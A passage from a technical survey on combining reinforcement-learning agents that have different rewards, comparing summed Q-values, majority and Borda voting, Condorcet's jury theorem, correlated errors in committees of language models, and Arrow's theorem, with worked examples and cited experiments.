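Here α is the learning rate, and a′ is the action the arbitrator takes in the next state, s′. Q-learning would replace Qᵢ(s′,a′) with member i's largest Q-value in s′. This is the only difference between the two rules, and it determines whether the member learns about a future in which the committee chooses the actions or one in which the member alone does.

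If the members store their values in tables and use the same learning rate, adding up their updates gives

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[Σᵢ rᵢ + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

which is the update of one SARSA learner with the summed reward. The committee therefore behaves exactly as that learner would. This explains Russell and Zimdars's main claim, that local SARSA leads to a globally optimal policy and local Q-learning does not. The committee needs the same conditions as a single SARSA learner, which must keep trying every action in every state while gradually exploring less and lowering its learning rate. "Optimal" here means optimal for the sum of the rewards as the designer has scaled them.

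Russell and Zimdars illustrated their results in two domains, which Laroche and colleagues describe as racing and scheduling. Russell and Zimdars also point out that a member can sometimes use a much smaller set of states and actions than the whole problem has. This is much of the appeal of splitting a task, but it can undermine the guarantee. For example, a member that sees only the food cannot predict when the agent will turn away from it to avoid a wolf.

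### Three assumptions about who acts next

Laroche and colleagues compared three assumptions a member could make about how the agent will act in later steps. An egocentric member assumes that it will choose every later action itself, an agnostic member assumes that the agent will act at random, and an empathic member assumes that the agent will follow the combined policy.

Agnostic members cannot create attractors, since they all assume the same future and their values add up correctly. But the sum is the value of a random policy, so an agent that acts greedily on it can be far too cautious. It would avoid a bridge, for example, because someone walking at random is likely to fall off. Empathic members use the same principle as local SARSA. Laroche and colleagues proved that the sum of empathic members' values reaches the global optimum if every member sees the full state, but the proof does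 not cover members with a partial view.

They tested all three in Pac-Boy, a game where the agent collects fruit in a 76-position maze while two ghosts move at random. The reward is 1 for each fruit and −10 for touching a ghost. The game has about 10²⁸ states, but each fruit's member received only the agent's position and whether that fruit was still there.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the egocentric agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. It did little better than linear Q-learning, a much simpler baseline. The agnostic agent rarely ate all the fruit. The empathic agent learned a nearly optimal policy within 10 epochs, even though its members had only a partial view. It sometimes struggled with the last few fruits.

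However, an egocentric agent with a discount factor of 0.4 also came close to the optimum, learned slightly faster than the empathic one and finished games about 20 turns sooner. Going to the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this game, so the agent lost little by ignoring the distant ones. When Laroche and colleagues added noise to the rewards, the empathic agent did better, even when its noise had 100 times the variance, because a small discount factor makes the value of a distant fruit too small to distinguish from noise.

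Egocentric values can also be easier to learn. In a separate test on a 5 × 5 grid, Laroche and colleagues fitted neural networks to only 1,000 examples of exact values. The networks learned egocentric values more readily than optimal ones, although a policy based on exact egocentric values was clearly worse than one based on exact optimal values. An engineer with limited data may therefore do better by training on egocentric values, at least when the discount factor is too low for attractors to matter.

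### Modular agents against single learners

The best-known success of this kind of agent is in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own member and summed the Q-values. Each member's values assumed random future actions, which makes them agnostic in Laroche and colleagues' terms. They compared their agent, HRA, with a single learner called A3C that received the same processed images:

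| | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| A3C, same images | 2,423 | 589 |

HRA also trained on far less experience than A3C, about 150 million frames against 800 million. But HRA's designers gave it an advantage by telling it which objects mattered, what each was worth and how to reuse what it had learned about reaching each location, so the gap in scores doesn't measure the effect of splitting the reward.

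A simpler experiment by van Seijen and colleagues isolates that effect better. An agent had to collect five fruits on a 10 × 10 grid, and HRA used the same network as DQN, a standard deep Q-learning method. HRA clearly outperformed DQN, and it did best with random-policy values. These add up to the random-policy value of the whole reward, so they also trained DQN to predict that total. DQN did worse with this target than with its usual one, which suggests that learning the parts separately helped even when the total was the same.

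The plain sum also caused trouble in Ms. Pac-Man, where the score rose to about 10,000 and then fell because the values for avoiding ghosts outweighed everything else when only a few pellets were left. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the point-scoring values in each state to run from 0 to 1, so the weights in their best agent's sum vary from state to state.

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares two agents that must keep four internal needs, such as food and water, near a target level of 5. One is a single learner that receives one reward for all four needs. The other is a modular agent that has a separate Q-network for each need and adds up the Q-values. Both have the same number of trainable parameters, about 1.09 million.

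The single learner needed a long initial period of random actions to do well, while the modular agent matched the best single learners with almost no deliberate exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules explore for one another, because an action that serves one module's need takes the agent to places the other modules would not have chosen. If they are right, the mismatch between the future a module assumes and the one it gets can be useful during training. They chose a discount factor of 0.5 because it suited the single learner best, but it also limited the harm from egocentric values.

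In a second test, they fixed one need at 20 halfway through training. The modular agent kept the other three needs stable, and the single learner did not clearly recover. But the reward formulas may explain much of this result. Each agent earned reward by reducing a measure of its distance from the targets. With dᵢ for the distance of need i, the measures were

- single learner: √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)
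- module i: √(dᵢ⁴) = dᵢ²

A need fixed at 20 is 15 away from its target and adds 50,625 to the sum under the single learner's square root. With two of the other needs on target, bringing the third from a distance of 1 to 0 earns the single learner about 0.002, compared with 1 if the fixed need were also on target. The module for that third need earns 1 in both cases. The single learner therefore lost most of its incentive to look after the other needs, and a fairer test would have given it the sum of the modules' rewards.

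A larger follow-up by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), again found that modular agents explored without being told to and coped better with changing environments. They also kept working well as the number of needs grew.

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) made a more controlled comparison in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They started from soft actor-critic, in which one network chooses actions and others estimate their Q-values. In their version, SAC-D, the estimating networks output a separate Q-value for each part of the reward. These Q-values are all estimated for the agent's current policy, so they sum to the correct total Q-value.

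Across eight simulated control tasks, a naive version of SAC-D did significantly worse than the original soft actor-critic. One cause was an error much like the one behind attractors. Soft actor-critic keeps two estimates of every Q-value and uses the lower one to avoid overestimation. The naive version took the lower estimate for each part separately. If one network estimates two parts at 3 and 1 and the other at 1 and 3, both totals are 4, but the separate minimums add up to 2. MacGlashan and colleagues fixed this by using all the estimates from whichever network had the lower total. With this change and a training method that reduces conflict between the parts, SAC-D slightly outperformed the original overall, though its scores varied more.

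They make no strong claim that splitting the reward improves performance, and value it mainly for diagnosis. For example, the separate values helped them see that a simulated walker was standing still early in training because the penalty for falling dominated its choices. When they started this penalty near zero and raised it gradually, the walker made more progress.

Recent work often uses "value decomposition" for a different problem. *SACHI* (2026) builds on QMIX, a method for teams in which every agent has its own body and chooses its own action. QMIX combines the agents' Q-values so that raising one never lowers the team's total. Each agent can therefore choose separately and still contribute to the best joint action. This guarantee does not help a committee, whose members must agree on a single action.

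*Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) is closer to the committee problem. It analyzes training one vision-language model on several rewards and bounds the loss from treating each reward separately. The loss is small when the rewards are few or nearly independent. But all the rewards are computed for the same policy, so there is no disagreement over who will act next.

### Combining agents that have finished training

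Averaging the Q-values of separately trained agents with different rewards is not utilitarian over many steps, even if those values are perfect. Each agent's Q-values assume that it will choose every later action, so the average combines returns from futures that cannot all happen. Agents that learn under shared control can form a utilitarian agent, because their Q-values estimate the returns they will actually receive.

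Trained agents can still be a starting point if their rewards are known. An engineer can hold the combined policy fixed, estimate each member's Q-values under it, let the combined agent act greedily on the sum of the new Q-values, and repeat. In the waiting example, one round is enough, because each member's new Q-value for waiting is 0 and the combined agent therefore leaves.

However, the corrected values are harder to reuse. If the agent always goes left, member 1's correct value for waiting is 0.9. If the engineer then gives member 2 more weight and the agent goes right, that value becomes 0. MacGlashan and colleagues note the same limit in their method: the separate values describe only the agent's learned policy and cannot be used to predict what it would do after retraining with new weights. Adding, removing or reweighting a member can therefore make every other member's Q-values out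 of date.

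## Majority and rank voting over actions

A committee can avoid the problem of units by voting. Each member submits its highest-valued action or its ranking of the actions, and the combining rule ignores the sizes of the Q-values. Ignoring those sizes also discards information about how much is at stake for each member.

### Counting first places and counting ranks

Majority voting works as follows in each state:

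1. Each member finds its greedy action, the one with its largest Q-value.
2. Each member gives that action one vote.
3. The combined agent takes the action with the most votes and breaks ties at random.

The name "majority voting" is misleading, because the winning action needs only more votes than any other, not more than half. Voting theorists call this rule plurality. In the table of five members and four actions, members 1 and 2 vote for a, member 3 for b, member 4 for c and member 5 for d, so a wins with two votes.

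Rank voting uses each member's whole ordering of the k actions:

1. Each member ranks the actions by Q-value.
2. Its best action gets k − 1 points, the next k − 2, and so on down to 0 for the worst.
3. The combined agent takes the action with the most points.

This is the Borda rule, named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. The five members award these points:

| Member | a | b | c | d |
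|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 11 | 5 | 8 |

Action b wins, although only one member ranks it first. An action's Borda score is also the number of times a member prefers it to another action. Three members prefer b to a, four prefer it to c and four prefer it to d, which again makes 11.

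Action a won the plurality vote because members 3, 4 and 5 split their votes among other actions. All three rank a last, so it would lose a two-way vote against any other action by 3 to 2. Action b would win all of its two-way votes, though in other tables the two-way majorities can form a cycle.

Vote splitting is a practical problem when many actions are nearly the same. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested a language-model agent that operates websites. At each step, the system sampled several candidate actions, grouped matching ones and executed the action with the most support. On the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 20 lowered the success rate from 22.6% to 15.1%, probably because votes were split among actions that had the same meaning but different wording.

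Near-duplicate actions distort rank voting in the opposite direction. If the menu also contained four slightly worse copies of d, d would beat b by 28 points to 27, because all five members rank d above its copies but only four rank b above them.

### What a ranking leaves out

Member 4 values action c at 40 and its second choice at 5, but it would submit the same ranking if it valued c at 5.1. Ignoring the size of the gap protects the committee if the 40 is an error. If the 40 is accurate, member 4 loses 35 units in the vote so that other members can gain much less.

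An action that is nearly the best for everyone can also lose. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example with three strategies for answering a set of queries, where each query acts as a voter. The strategy with the highest total utility is never the best one for any single query, and it loses under the Borda rule. Here are some illustrative values, with members in place of queries, that lead to the same Borda scores:

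| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Member 2 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Total value | 20 | 10 | 27 |
| Borda points | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| First places | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Action z gives every member 90% of what it could get, yet x wins under both voting rules.

Voting also doesn't correct what a Q-value assumes about the future. Suppose the agent that waited forever has three members, each with its own exit and each expecting to take control on the next step. All three rank their own exit first and waiting second. Waiting gets 6 Borda points and each exit gets 4 (each member splits points equally between the two exits it values at 0), so the agent waits forever. This happens at any discount factor above 0, because any positive value for waiting is enough to rank it second. Adding up the Q-values causes the same failure only at discount factors above 1/3. Majority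 voting does better here because waiting gets no votes, so the agent leaves through a random exit.

### Votes as protection against mismatched scales

Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015), in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, used voting because they did not know the right scale for their members' rewards. They wanted to speed up learning with hints from the designer, in the form of a function Φ(s) that guesses how promising each state is. A method called potential-based reward shaping adds this bonus to the reward for moving from s to s′:

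F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole future, the discounted bonuses cancel except for the first term. The Q-value of every action in s therefore changes by −Φ(s), and the best action stays the best. A good hint can speed up learning, but one that is scaled too large can obscure the true reward for a long time.

They solved this by training one member for each combination of hint and scale, all from the same stream of experience, and letting the members vote. In mountain car, a standard test in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, the hints rewarded moving right, being high up and going fast. Five scales for each hint, plus one member without hints, made an ensemble of 16. One such ensemble used scales from 20 to 100, and another used scales from 1 to 10,000. Over 1,000 runs, neither differed significantly from a three-member ensemble whose scales they had tuned in advance. Majority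 and rank voting didn't differ significantly from each other either.

A second test, balancing a pole on a cart, used two hints and 11 members. The full ensemble eventually performed as well as one built from the better hint alone, so the votes of the weaker half did no lasting harm. Neither test compared voting with averaging Q-values, so the results show that voting can work when scales differ by a factor of 10,000, but not how badly averaging would have done.

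These members have different reward functions, but their interests don't conflict. Once fully trained, they all agree on which actions are best.

### Ensemble methods as elections

Chourasia and Singla derived their matches between ensemble methods and voting rules from a single framework. Each voter gives a score to a set of candidates, and the rule elects the set with the largest total score. When the set contains a single action, different scores reproduce different ensemble methods:

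| Ensemble method | Score that a member gives an action | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 1 for its favorite, otherwise 0 | Plurality |
| Rank voting | Number of actions ranked below it | Borda |
| Averaged Q-values | The Q-value | Largest total utility |
| Following one member for an episode | The Q-value of the favorite, if the member is the one drawn | Random ballot |

The proofs are short because replacing "utility" with "Q-value" in the voting rule gives the ensemble method. Boltzmann addition averages the members' softmax probabilities and samples an action from the average. It also fits the framework if each member's utility for an action is its probability of taking that action.

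Their paper calls the sum of utilities "majority judgment", which can mislead because the term normally refers to a rule that elects the candidate with the highest median grade. In the five-member table, the medians are 0 for a, 5 for b, 1 for c and 4 for d, so the median rule picks b, while the sum picks c. Like a vote, the median is unaffected by the size of member 4's outlier, but it still requires the members to use a common scale.

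In practice, the framework is mainly useful for bringing in rules that elect several candidates. An agent can perform only one action at a time, so Chourasia and Singla have it choose at random among the elected actions. Suppose the five members elect two actions. Borda picks b and d, the two with the most points. The Chamberlin–Courant rule counts only the points each member gives to the elected action it ranks higher. It picks a and b, which score 13 as a pair, because members 1 and 2 then have their favorite in the set.

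### Experiments with members that share a reward

*Ensemble Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning* (Marco Wiering and Hado van Hasselt, 2008) is an early comparison of majority voting, rank voting, Boltzmann addition and Boltzmann multiplication, which multiplies the ensemble members' softmax probabilities and rescales the products to sum to 1. The ensembles combined five learning algorithms, including Q-learning and SARSA, on five maze tasks. Majority voting and Boltzmann multiplication significantly outperformed the single algorithms, while rank voting and Boltzmann addition did not.

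Hans and Udluft, in *Ensembles of Neural Networks for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2010), compared majority voting directly with averaging. Their agents learned to balance a pole from recordings of random actions, in which the pole fell after about six steps. A successful policy had to keep it up for 3,000. They generated 50 sets of recordings and used two kinds of network, a standard one with four layers and a deeper one with ten. With 100 recorded episodes per set, these were the numbers of successful policies out of 50:

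| Members | Majority voting | Averaged Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| 20 standard | 48 | 50 |
| 20 deep | 48 | 42 |
| 20 standard and 20 deep | 50 | 44 |

A single standard network succeeded 37 times and a single deep one 24 times. Both ways of combining them therefore helped a lot, and voting was no better than averaging for standard networks. Voting's advantage was clearest in the mixed ensembles, where it did better than averaging at every ensemble size and amount of data tested. Hans and Udluft suggest that Q-values from different networks may have different ranges, and that one very bad network can dominate an average but has only one vote.

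Chourasia and Singla's experiments measured exploration more than accuracy. Their agents had to find keys, open doors and cross rooms in grid worlds where they earned nothing until they completed the task. Each ensemble had 10 members and trained for 2 million steps on each of 48 random maps. The scores below are the peaks of smoothed reward, on a scale where 1 would be immediate success:

| Rule | Door and key | Six rooms | Key corridor | Obstructed maze |
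|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged Q-values | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Rank voting | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Majority voting | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| One member per episode | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Borda, several winners | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Plurality, several winners | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Chamberlin–Courant | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

The rules that favor broad agreement almost never solved the tasks. Chourasia and Singla attribute the other rules' success to diversity and proportional representation, the principle that a group of voters should have influence in proportion to its size. When no member has learned where the reward is, giving minorities some control makes the agent explore more.

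But the successful rules also made the agent behave more randomly. Chourasia and Singla hand-tuned a threshold that controls how many actions each rule elects. For plurality, the threshold equaled the number of members, which suggests that the agent chose among every action that was some member's favorite. The experiment can't separate the benefit of fair representation from that of extra randomness. It also gives little evidence about which rule would be best after training, when an agent no longer needs to explore.

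A more recent comparison is less favorable to voting. *Multiple Weaks Win Single Strong* (Song, Hao and colleagues, 2025) combined agents trained on 13 Atari games with the same algorithm from different random starting points. Majority voting had a higher average score than the best single agent in only 5 games. Rank voting, Boltzmann addition and a plain sum of action probabilities each did so in 6, and Boltzmann multiplication in 8. With five runs per game and large variation between runs, these counts don't establish an order among the rules. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, majority voting scored 442 against 874 for the best single agent, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

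Song and colleagues built an alternative to voting in which a language model sorts game screens into a few kinds of situation, and the agent with the best record in the current situation takes control. This method beat the best single agent in 12 of the 13 games. All of these agents had trained only briefly and played poorly, so the results may not carry over to strong ones.

Voting is also uncommon in current deep reinforcement learning. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) lists the combining rules of many well-known ensembles. Most use the mean or minimum of the Q-values or pick members at random. Majority voting is an option in two, UCB Explore and SEERL.

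In all the experiments that compared these rules, the members shared one reward. The results therefore concern estimation errors and exploration, and they don't show whether voting is a good way to settle conflicts between members with different rewards.

### The jury theorem

For members with a shared reward, the classic argument for voting is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, another 18th-century French mathematician. Suppose that n members choose between two actions, one of which is right. Each member is right with probability p, independently of the others. For odd n, the probability that the majority is right is

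P = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summing over every k above n/2

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k members are right. For five members with p = 0.7, the terms for three, four and five correct votes are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the probability that the majority is right is about 0.84. With 25 members this probability is 0.98, and it approaches 1 as the committee grows. If p is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single member. For example, a majority of five members with p = 0.4 is right only 32% of the time.

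The margin of a vote is informative too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right when it wins by d votes:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ)

At p = 0.7, a 5–0 vote is right about 99% of the time, a 4–1 vote 93%, and a 3–2 vote 70%. A single member is also right 70% of the time, so the committee's advantage comes entirely from the 5–0 and 4–1 votes.

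Agents usually have more than two actions. The right one then needs more support than each alternative, but not more than half of the votes. If each of five members picks the right action with probability 0.4 and each of three wrong ones with probability 0.2, the vote is right about 51% of the time. *PACE* (2026) gives a lower bound for K independent votes over m options, where d is now the gap between the probability of the right option and that of its closest rival:

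P ≥ 1 − (m − 1) exp(−Kd²/2)

In this example the bound is negative, and therefore useless, for five members, and it reaches 0.945 for 200. It guarantees that large committees succeed but gives little information about the small ones that engineers usually build.

Voting can lower accuracy even when members are right more than half the time on average. Suppose that each member is right with probability 0.9 in half of the states and 0.3 in the other half, for an average of 0.6. A majority vote of five raises accuracy to 0.99 in the states where members are usually right, but lowers it to 0.16 where they are usually wrong, so the average falls to 0.58.

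The theorem also concerns single decisions, while an agent has to follow a plan. Hans and Udluft point out that a task may have two equally good solutions. If some members have learned one and some the other, voting in each state can mix the two into something worse than either. One remedy they mention is to follow only the member that most often agrees with the majority.

### Correlated errors

Shared mistakes weaken the jury theorem's conclusion, just as they limit the gain from averaging. A variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that if each pair of n members has correlation ρ, the share of correct votes varies as much as it would with n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent members. At ρ = 0.3, five members are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones and a hundred to about 3.3. Adding more members cannot raise this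 number above 1/ρ.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) works out how accurate a majority can become in a model where a shared random factor and private noise together determine each member's errors. As the committee grows without limit, its accuracy approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the latent variables that determine whether each member votes correctly. For p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3, the limit is 0.83, so an infinite committee with this correlation is slightly less accurate than five independent members.

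Correlated errors can remove much of the benefit of voting. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three language-model classifiers to identify speakers in recordings of council meetings, with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. If their errors were independent, at least two would be right about 94% of the time. The actual vote was right 87.7% of the time, one point better than the best classifier. All three classifiers used the same underlying model and differed only in the input they received.

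In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer. But when models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong answer, so the correct minority was outvoted. A team that did not know in advance which model was best might still have preferred the vote to a model picked at random.

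*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested whether question difficulty alone explains such shared errors. It compared the real judges' votes with those of simulated judges that err independently but as often as the real ones do on questions of similar difficulty. The nine language-model judges provided only about as much evidence as two independent ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) examined the votes of 28 models on four tasks. It concluded that a committee may need a threshold other than a simple majority when wrongly accepting something is more or less harmful than wrongly rejecting it, and that the best threshold depends on how correlated the errors are.

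These committees answer questions rather than control an agent over many steps, but reinforcement learning can cause the same problem. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) studied language models trained on math problems with rewards for correct answers. Using the whole training budget on one model improved its single answers but made a majority vote over 16 samples less accurate. Splitting the same budget among several separately trained add-ons gave a more accurate vote because their errors were less alike.

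If members have different rewards, the theorem does not apply, because there may be no action that is right for all of them. A larger committee with the same mix of rewards would make the same choices, and making its members more independent would not make those choices more correct.

### Reward learning as a Borda count

A Borda count can also arise where nobody set out to hold a vote. Developers often train language models on human comparisons, in which annotators see two responses and pick the better one. A reward model then learns a score r for each response, usually by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula:

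probability of preferring y to y′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on what this procedure does when annotators disagree. With unlimited comparisons and a separate adjustable score for every response, the learned scores rank the responses by Borda count. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses by actual win rate. If the five members were annotators who compared each pair of the four actions equally often, b would win 11 of its 15 comparisons and get the highest score, followed by d, a and c.

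The result inherits Borda's tendency to favor broadly acceptable options. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Three people rank blue first, red second and green last, while the other two rank red first, green second and blue last. Red beats blue by 7 points to 6, although a majority prefers blue to both alternatives.

Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first replace the annotators' judgments on each pair with the majority's choice. The learned ranking then follows Copeland's rule instead, which ranks options by how many two-way votes they win. For the five members, this moves option a from third place to last, since it loses all three of its two-way votes by 3 to 2. Discarding the two dissenting judgments on each pair makes sense if they were mistakes, but if members 1 and 2 really do prefer a, it removes the only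 evidence in the data that a was anyone's first choice.

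## Why action votes do not add up to one consistent preference

When a committee compares actions two at a time, its majorities can run in a circle. Three members and three actions are enough:

| Member | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Each committee member ranks actions x, y and z consistently, but members 1 and 3 prefer x to y, members 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and members 2 and 3 prefer z to x. The committee's majority preferences therefore form a cycle. Condorcet discovered both this paradox and the jury theorem (*Arrow's Theorem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014).

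A trader can use this circle to make every member lose. Suppose the agent has x, and the trader offers to replace it with z if each member pays 1. Members 2 and 3 would each gain 5 from the switch, so they outvote member 1 and accept. The trader then offers y for z on the same terms, which members 1 and 2 accept, and then x for y, which members 1 and 3 accept. The agent has x again and every member has paid 3, which fails the unanimity check. An agent that added up the values would refuse all three trades, because each action totals 15 and switching gains nothing to offset the fee. The trick works only if members treat each vote as the last one. If they could foresee the third offer, a majority would reject the second.

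A committee can also protect itself from exploitation by requiring unanimous consent for any change. The essay *Why Subagents?* describes a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each vetoes any change that makes it worse off. This committee's preferences are incomplete, because it does not rank pepperoni against mushrooms, and it keeps whichever it starts with.

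Majority voting and rank voting score all the actions in a menu at once, so they cannot produce a cycle within one menu. In this example, each action gets one first-place vote and three Borda points, and the agent has to break the tie. Whichever action it picks, one of the other two beats it 2 to 1 in a two-way vote, so the agent fails the menu check.

### Arrow's theorem for modular agents

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can meet three conditions and still turn every set of individual rankings into a group ranking that may have ties but no cycles. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, have no dictator, and compare any two options using only the members' preferences between those two.

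Trained agents supply Q-values, which contain more information than rankings. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argued that the problem remains for agents built from modules. As Simpkins and Isbell summarize the result, no rule for choosing among three or more actions meets all five of these conditions:

1. Universality: the rule can handle any set of members.
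2. Unanimity: if every member prefers an action, the agent takes it.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the comparison of two actions depends only on the members' values for those two.
4. Scale invariance: rescaling one member's Q-values does not change the choice.
5. Non-dictatorship: no member always gets its way.

The wording of independence here follows Arrow. Simpkins and Isbell apply it to each module's own preferences, which would not restrict the combining rule. Their list of conditions also leaves out Arrow's requirement that the rule produce a ranking. An agent needs only one action at a time, but its choices from different sets of actions fit a single utility function only if they fit a single ranking.

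For the theorem, they cite a 1980 paper by the economist Kevin Roberts, which works out which rules are possible when a group has utility numbers instead of rankings. In *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006), Roberts credits Amartya Sen with first proving that such numbers do not help if they cannot be compared between people. Suppose member 1 values x at 10 and y at 5. If the unit and zero point of its scale are arbitrary, the values could just as well be 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 999. The size of the gap is meaningful only relative to a third action, which independence excludes from the comparison. The only information left is that member 1 prefers x to y, so Arrow's theorem applies.

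This argument depends on the zero point being arbitrary. If every Q-value were positive and zero had a fixed meaning, an agent could rank actions by the product of the members' values. Multiplying one member's values by 10 would multiply every product by 10 and leave the ranking unchanged, and the rule would meet the other conditions too.

Comparisons between members also make more rules possible. Roberts reports that if only gains and losses are comparable, the remaining rules are weighted sums of utilities. If only levels are comparable, so that the group can tell who is better off but not by how much, the group must judge each outcome by the level of a single member, such as the worst-off.

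Each combining rule gives up something different:

| Combining rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Majority votes on pairs | A ranking without cycles |
| Majority or rank voting on a menu | Independence |
| Summed Q-values | Scale invariance |
| Q-values divided by their spread on the menu | Independence |
| Obeying one member | Non-dictatorship |
| Changing only by unanimous consent | A complete ranking |

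For example, if member 2 in the cycle swaps its second and third choices, x rises to 4 Borda points and overtakes y, which stays at 3, even though no member has changed how it ranks x against y.

A designer could also give up universality by allowing only certain kinds of disagreement. Suppose the actions are speeds, and each member ranks speeds lower the further they are from its top choice. The economist Duncan Black showed that in this case, with an odd number of members, majority preferences between pairs of speeds cannot form a cycle.

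Bhat and colleagues chose to give up non-dictatorship. They proposed a "benevolent dictator", an extra module that selects the agent's action, but did not specify its algorithm. Arbi-Q later provided one. Simpkins's thesis, *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language* (2017), describes the extra reward that this module needs as a small burden compared with the benefit of reusing the other modules unchanged.

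Arrow's theorem shows only that the five conditions cannot all hold together, so it does not support Simpkins and Isbell's claim that the other conditions will still hold. Arbi-Q respects unanimous first choices because it always follows one of its modules.

### Three steps, left or right

Voting can also fail when every vote has a clear majority and no cycle is in sight. Suppose three members share an agent that goes left or right at each of three steps. Their gains are:

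| Step | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 for member 1 | 1 each for members 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 3 for member 2 | 1 each for members 1 and 3 |
| 3 | 3 for member 3 | 1 each for members 1 and 2 |

At every step, two members prefer right, so the agent goes right three times and each member gets 2. If it had gone left three times, each member would have got 3. The vote fails the unanimity check even though every member has full information about the gains and no choice affects later steps. Adding the members' values would select left every time, because left is worth 3 in total at each step and right is worth 2. This is one advantage of having members report values instead of recommending actions. Russell and Zimdars also favored reporting values.

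W-learning, which Gupta and colleagues describe, would also work here. It gives control to the member that would lose the most if its preferred action were not chosen, so it would go left at every step. But suppose there are five members and five steps, and at each step a different member gains 3 from left while the other four gain 1 each from right. W-learning would still go left every time, giving each member a total of 3, although going right every time would give each of them 4.

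The three-step example also contains a cycle, which appears when the members compare whole plans:

| Plan | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Left, right, right | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Left, left, right | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Left, left, left | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 12 |

The other four plans have the same gains with the members' roles exchanged. In a two-way vote, each plan beats the one below it by 2 to 1. Voting step by step therefore moves the agent up the table, changing one left move to a right move each time, until it reaches the top plan, which every member likes less than the bottom one.

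Rank voting over whole plans picks left every time, when plans that a member values equally share their points. It passes the unanimity check because if every member ranks one plan above another, the higher-ranked plan gets more points from every member.

### Ranking policies by volume

Eight plans are easy to rank, but an environment with 243 states and 6 actions has about 10¹⁸⁹ deterministic policies. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, found a way to vote on policies without listing them. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

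d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summing over all steps t from 0

Member i's expected return, apart from a constant factor, is then a weighted sum of its rewards:

Jᵢ = Σ d(s,a)Rᵢ(s,a), summing over all states and actions

A set of frequencies is possible only if none is negative and, for every state s, the visits add up correctly:

Σₐ d(s,a) = (1 − γ)P(s₀ = s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′)d(s′,a′), with the last sum over all s′ and a′

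These conditions are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a cube but usually with many more dimensions. Each point d in the polytope corresponds to a policy that takes action a in state s with probability d(s,a)/Σd(s,a′).

Volume then takes the place of rank. For each policy, Fᵢ is the fraction of the polytope's volume that contains policies worth no more to member i. An F of 0.9 means that the member likes the policy at least as much as 90% of all policies. Changing the unit or zero point of its reward leaves F unchanged. Alamdari and colleagues use F to carry over four ideas from social choice:

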